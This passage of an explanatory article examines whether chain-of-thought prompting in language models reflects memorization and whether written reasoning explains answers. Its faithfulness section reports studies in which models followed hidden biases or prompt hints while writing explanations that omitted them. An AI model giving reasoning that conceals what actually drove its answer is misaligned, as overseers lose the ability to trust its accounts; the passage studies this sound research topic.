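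The low scores without steps are better evidence against memorization. A model that has memorized an answer should be able to give it at once, but Codex scored 44.0 percent on MultiArith without steps and 96.2 percent with them. Greenblatt saw probable memorization when he tested Opus 4.5 on three well-known sources of competition problems. It got 80 to 90 percent right without writing any steps, and did as well on hard problems as on easy ones. He concluded that the problems had leaked into its training data, and left them out of his experiments.

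Prompting for steps also helped on puzzles that researchers had generated at random, whose answers the models could not have memorized from the web. This is evidence against the explanation that the models had memorized worked solutions and recited them only when a prompt called for steps. In one puzzle, the model had to join the last letters of four random names (with two names, "Amy Brown" gives "yn"). InstructGPT got 0.2 percent right when it answered at once and 57.6 percent when prompted with "Let's think step by step". In another, it had to say whether a coin was still heads up after four named people had each flipped it or left it alone. Prompting for steps raised its score from 53.8 percent, about what guessing would give, to 87.8 percent, using the better of two ways of asking for the final answer.

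However, the models had probably learned the usual patterns of such problems. When Wang, Min and colleagues used irrelevant exemplars, InstructGPT often ignored the question and wrote about topics such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. The researchers suspect that these topics are common in the math problems it was trained on. MultiArith has only six types of problem, so it is a weak test of whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

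The ability that the prompts brought out in 2022 was more general than recalling memorized answers, but it did not extend to every kind of reasoning. Kojima and colleagues' sentence, "Let's think step by step," lowered InstructGPT's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, from 68.8 to 64.6 percent. PaLM did improve on some commonsense tasks when given worked examples, for instance from 80.5 to 95.4 percent at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible. But Sprague and colleagues later found that the large benefits were mostly in mathematics and logic.

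### Does the chain explain the answer?

A chain of thought reads like an account of how the model got its answer. To check these accounts, Kojima and colleagues read 50 chains from MultiArith problems that InstructGPT had solved without exemplars and another 50 from problems it had solved with them. They judged the steps correct in 94 percent of the first set and 98 percent of the second. On CommonsenseQA the figure was only 78 percent, partly because a model can pick the right option for a bad reason.

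Wei and colleagues examined the reasoning chains for 50 GSM8K problems that LaMDA had solved, and found that only one or two had reached the answer by luck (the paper gives both numbers). In one problem, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go into a cave, and the question is how many are left. LaMDA worked out that 12 were in the cave and stopped there, but 12 is also the number left.

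These checks show that the steps were valid, but not that they produced the answer. Researchers call a chain faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. A model could compute an answer first and then generate a sound argument for it. Wei and colleagues left open both how the network arrives at an answer and whether it is "reasoning" at all.

Later experiments found clearly unfaithful chains. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a bias in the exemplars, such as the correct option always being A, and then write plausible explanations that never mentioned it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers put hints to the answer in the prompt. According to Brauer and colleagues, in many settings the reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used less than 20 percent of the time, though they did so much more often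 in some others.

MultiArith problems contain no such hints, and there is good reason to think that the steps helped produce the answers of 2022 models. Without the steps, InstructGPT failed on most of the problems. Its answers also followed from its steps when the steps were wrong. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after a ride on the ferris wheel. InstructGPT correctly calculated that the ride had cost 81 dollars, but then subtracted this from the 117 dollars paid for all the tickets and answered 36. If it had computed the right answer before writing the steps, the extra step should not have changed it.

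Brauer and colleagues' work with DeepSeek V3 gives some more direct evidence. When the model solved linked equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. This is consistent with the model calculating as it went, although any model has to represent a number internally before writing it. With dots in place of the written steps, the model worked out the same values without any of them appearing in the text.

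A chain of thought is probably a better guide to how a model got its answer when the model could not have got there without it. InstructGPT needed the chain for most MultiArith problems. A model like Opus 4.5 probably does not, since it can often do five to seven operations without writing anything and may know the answer to a two-step problem before it starts to explain.
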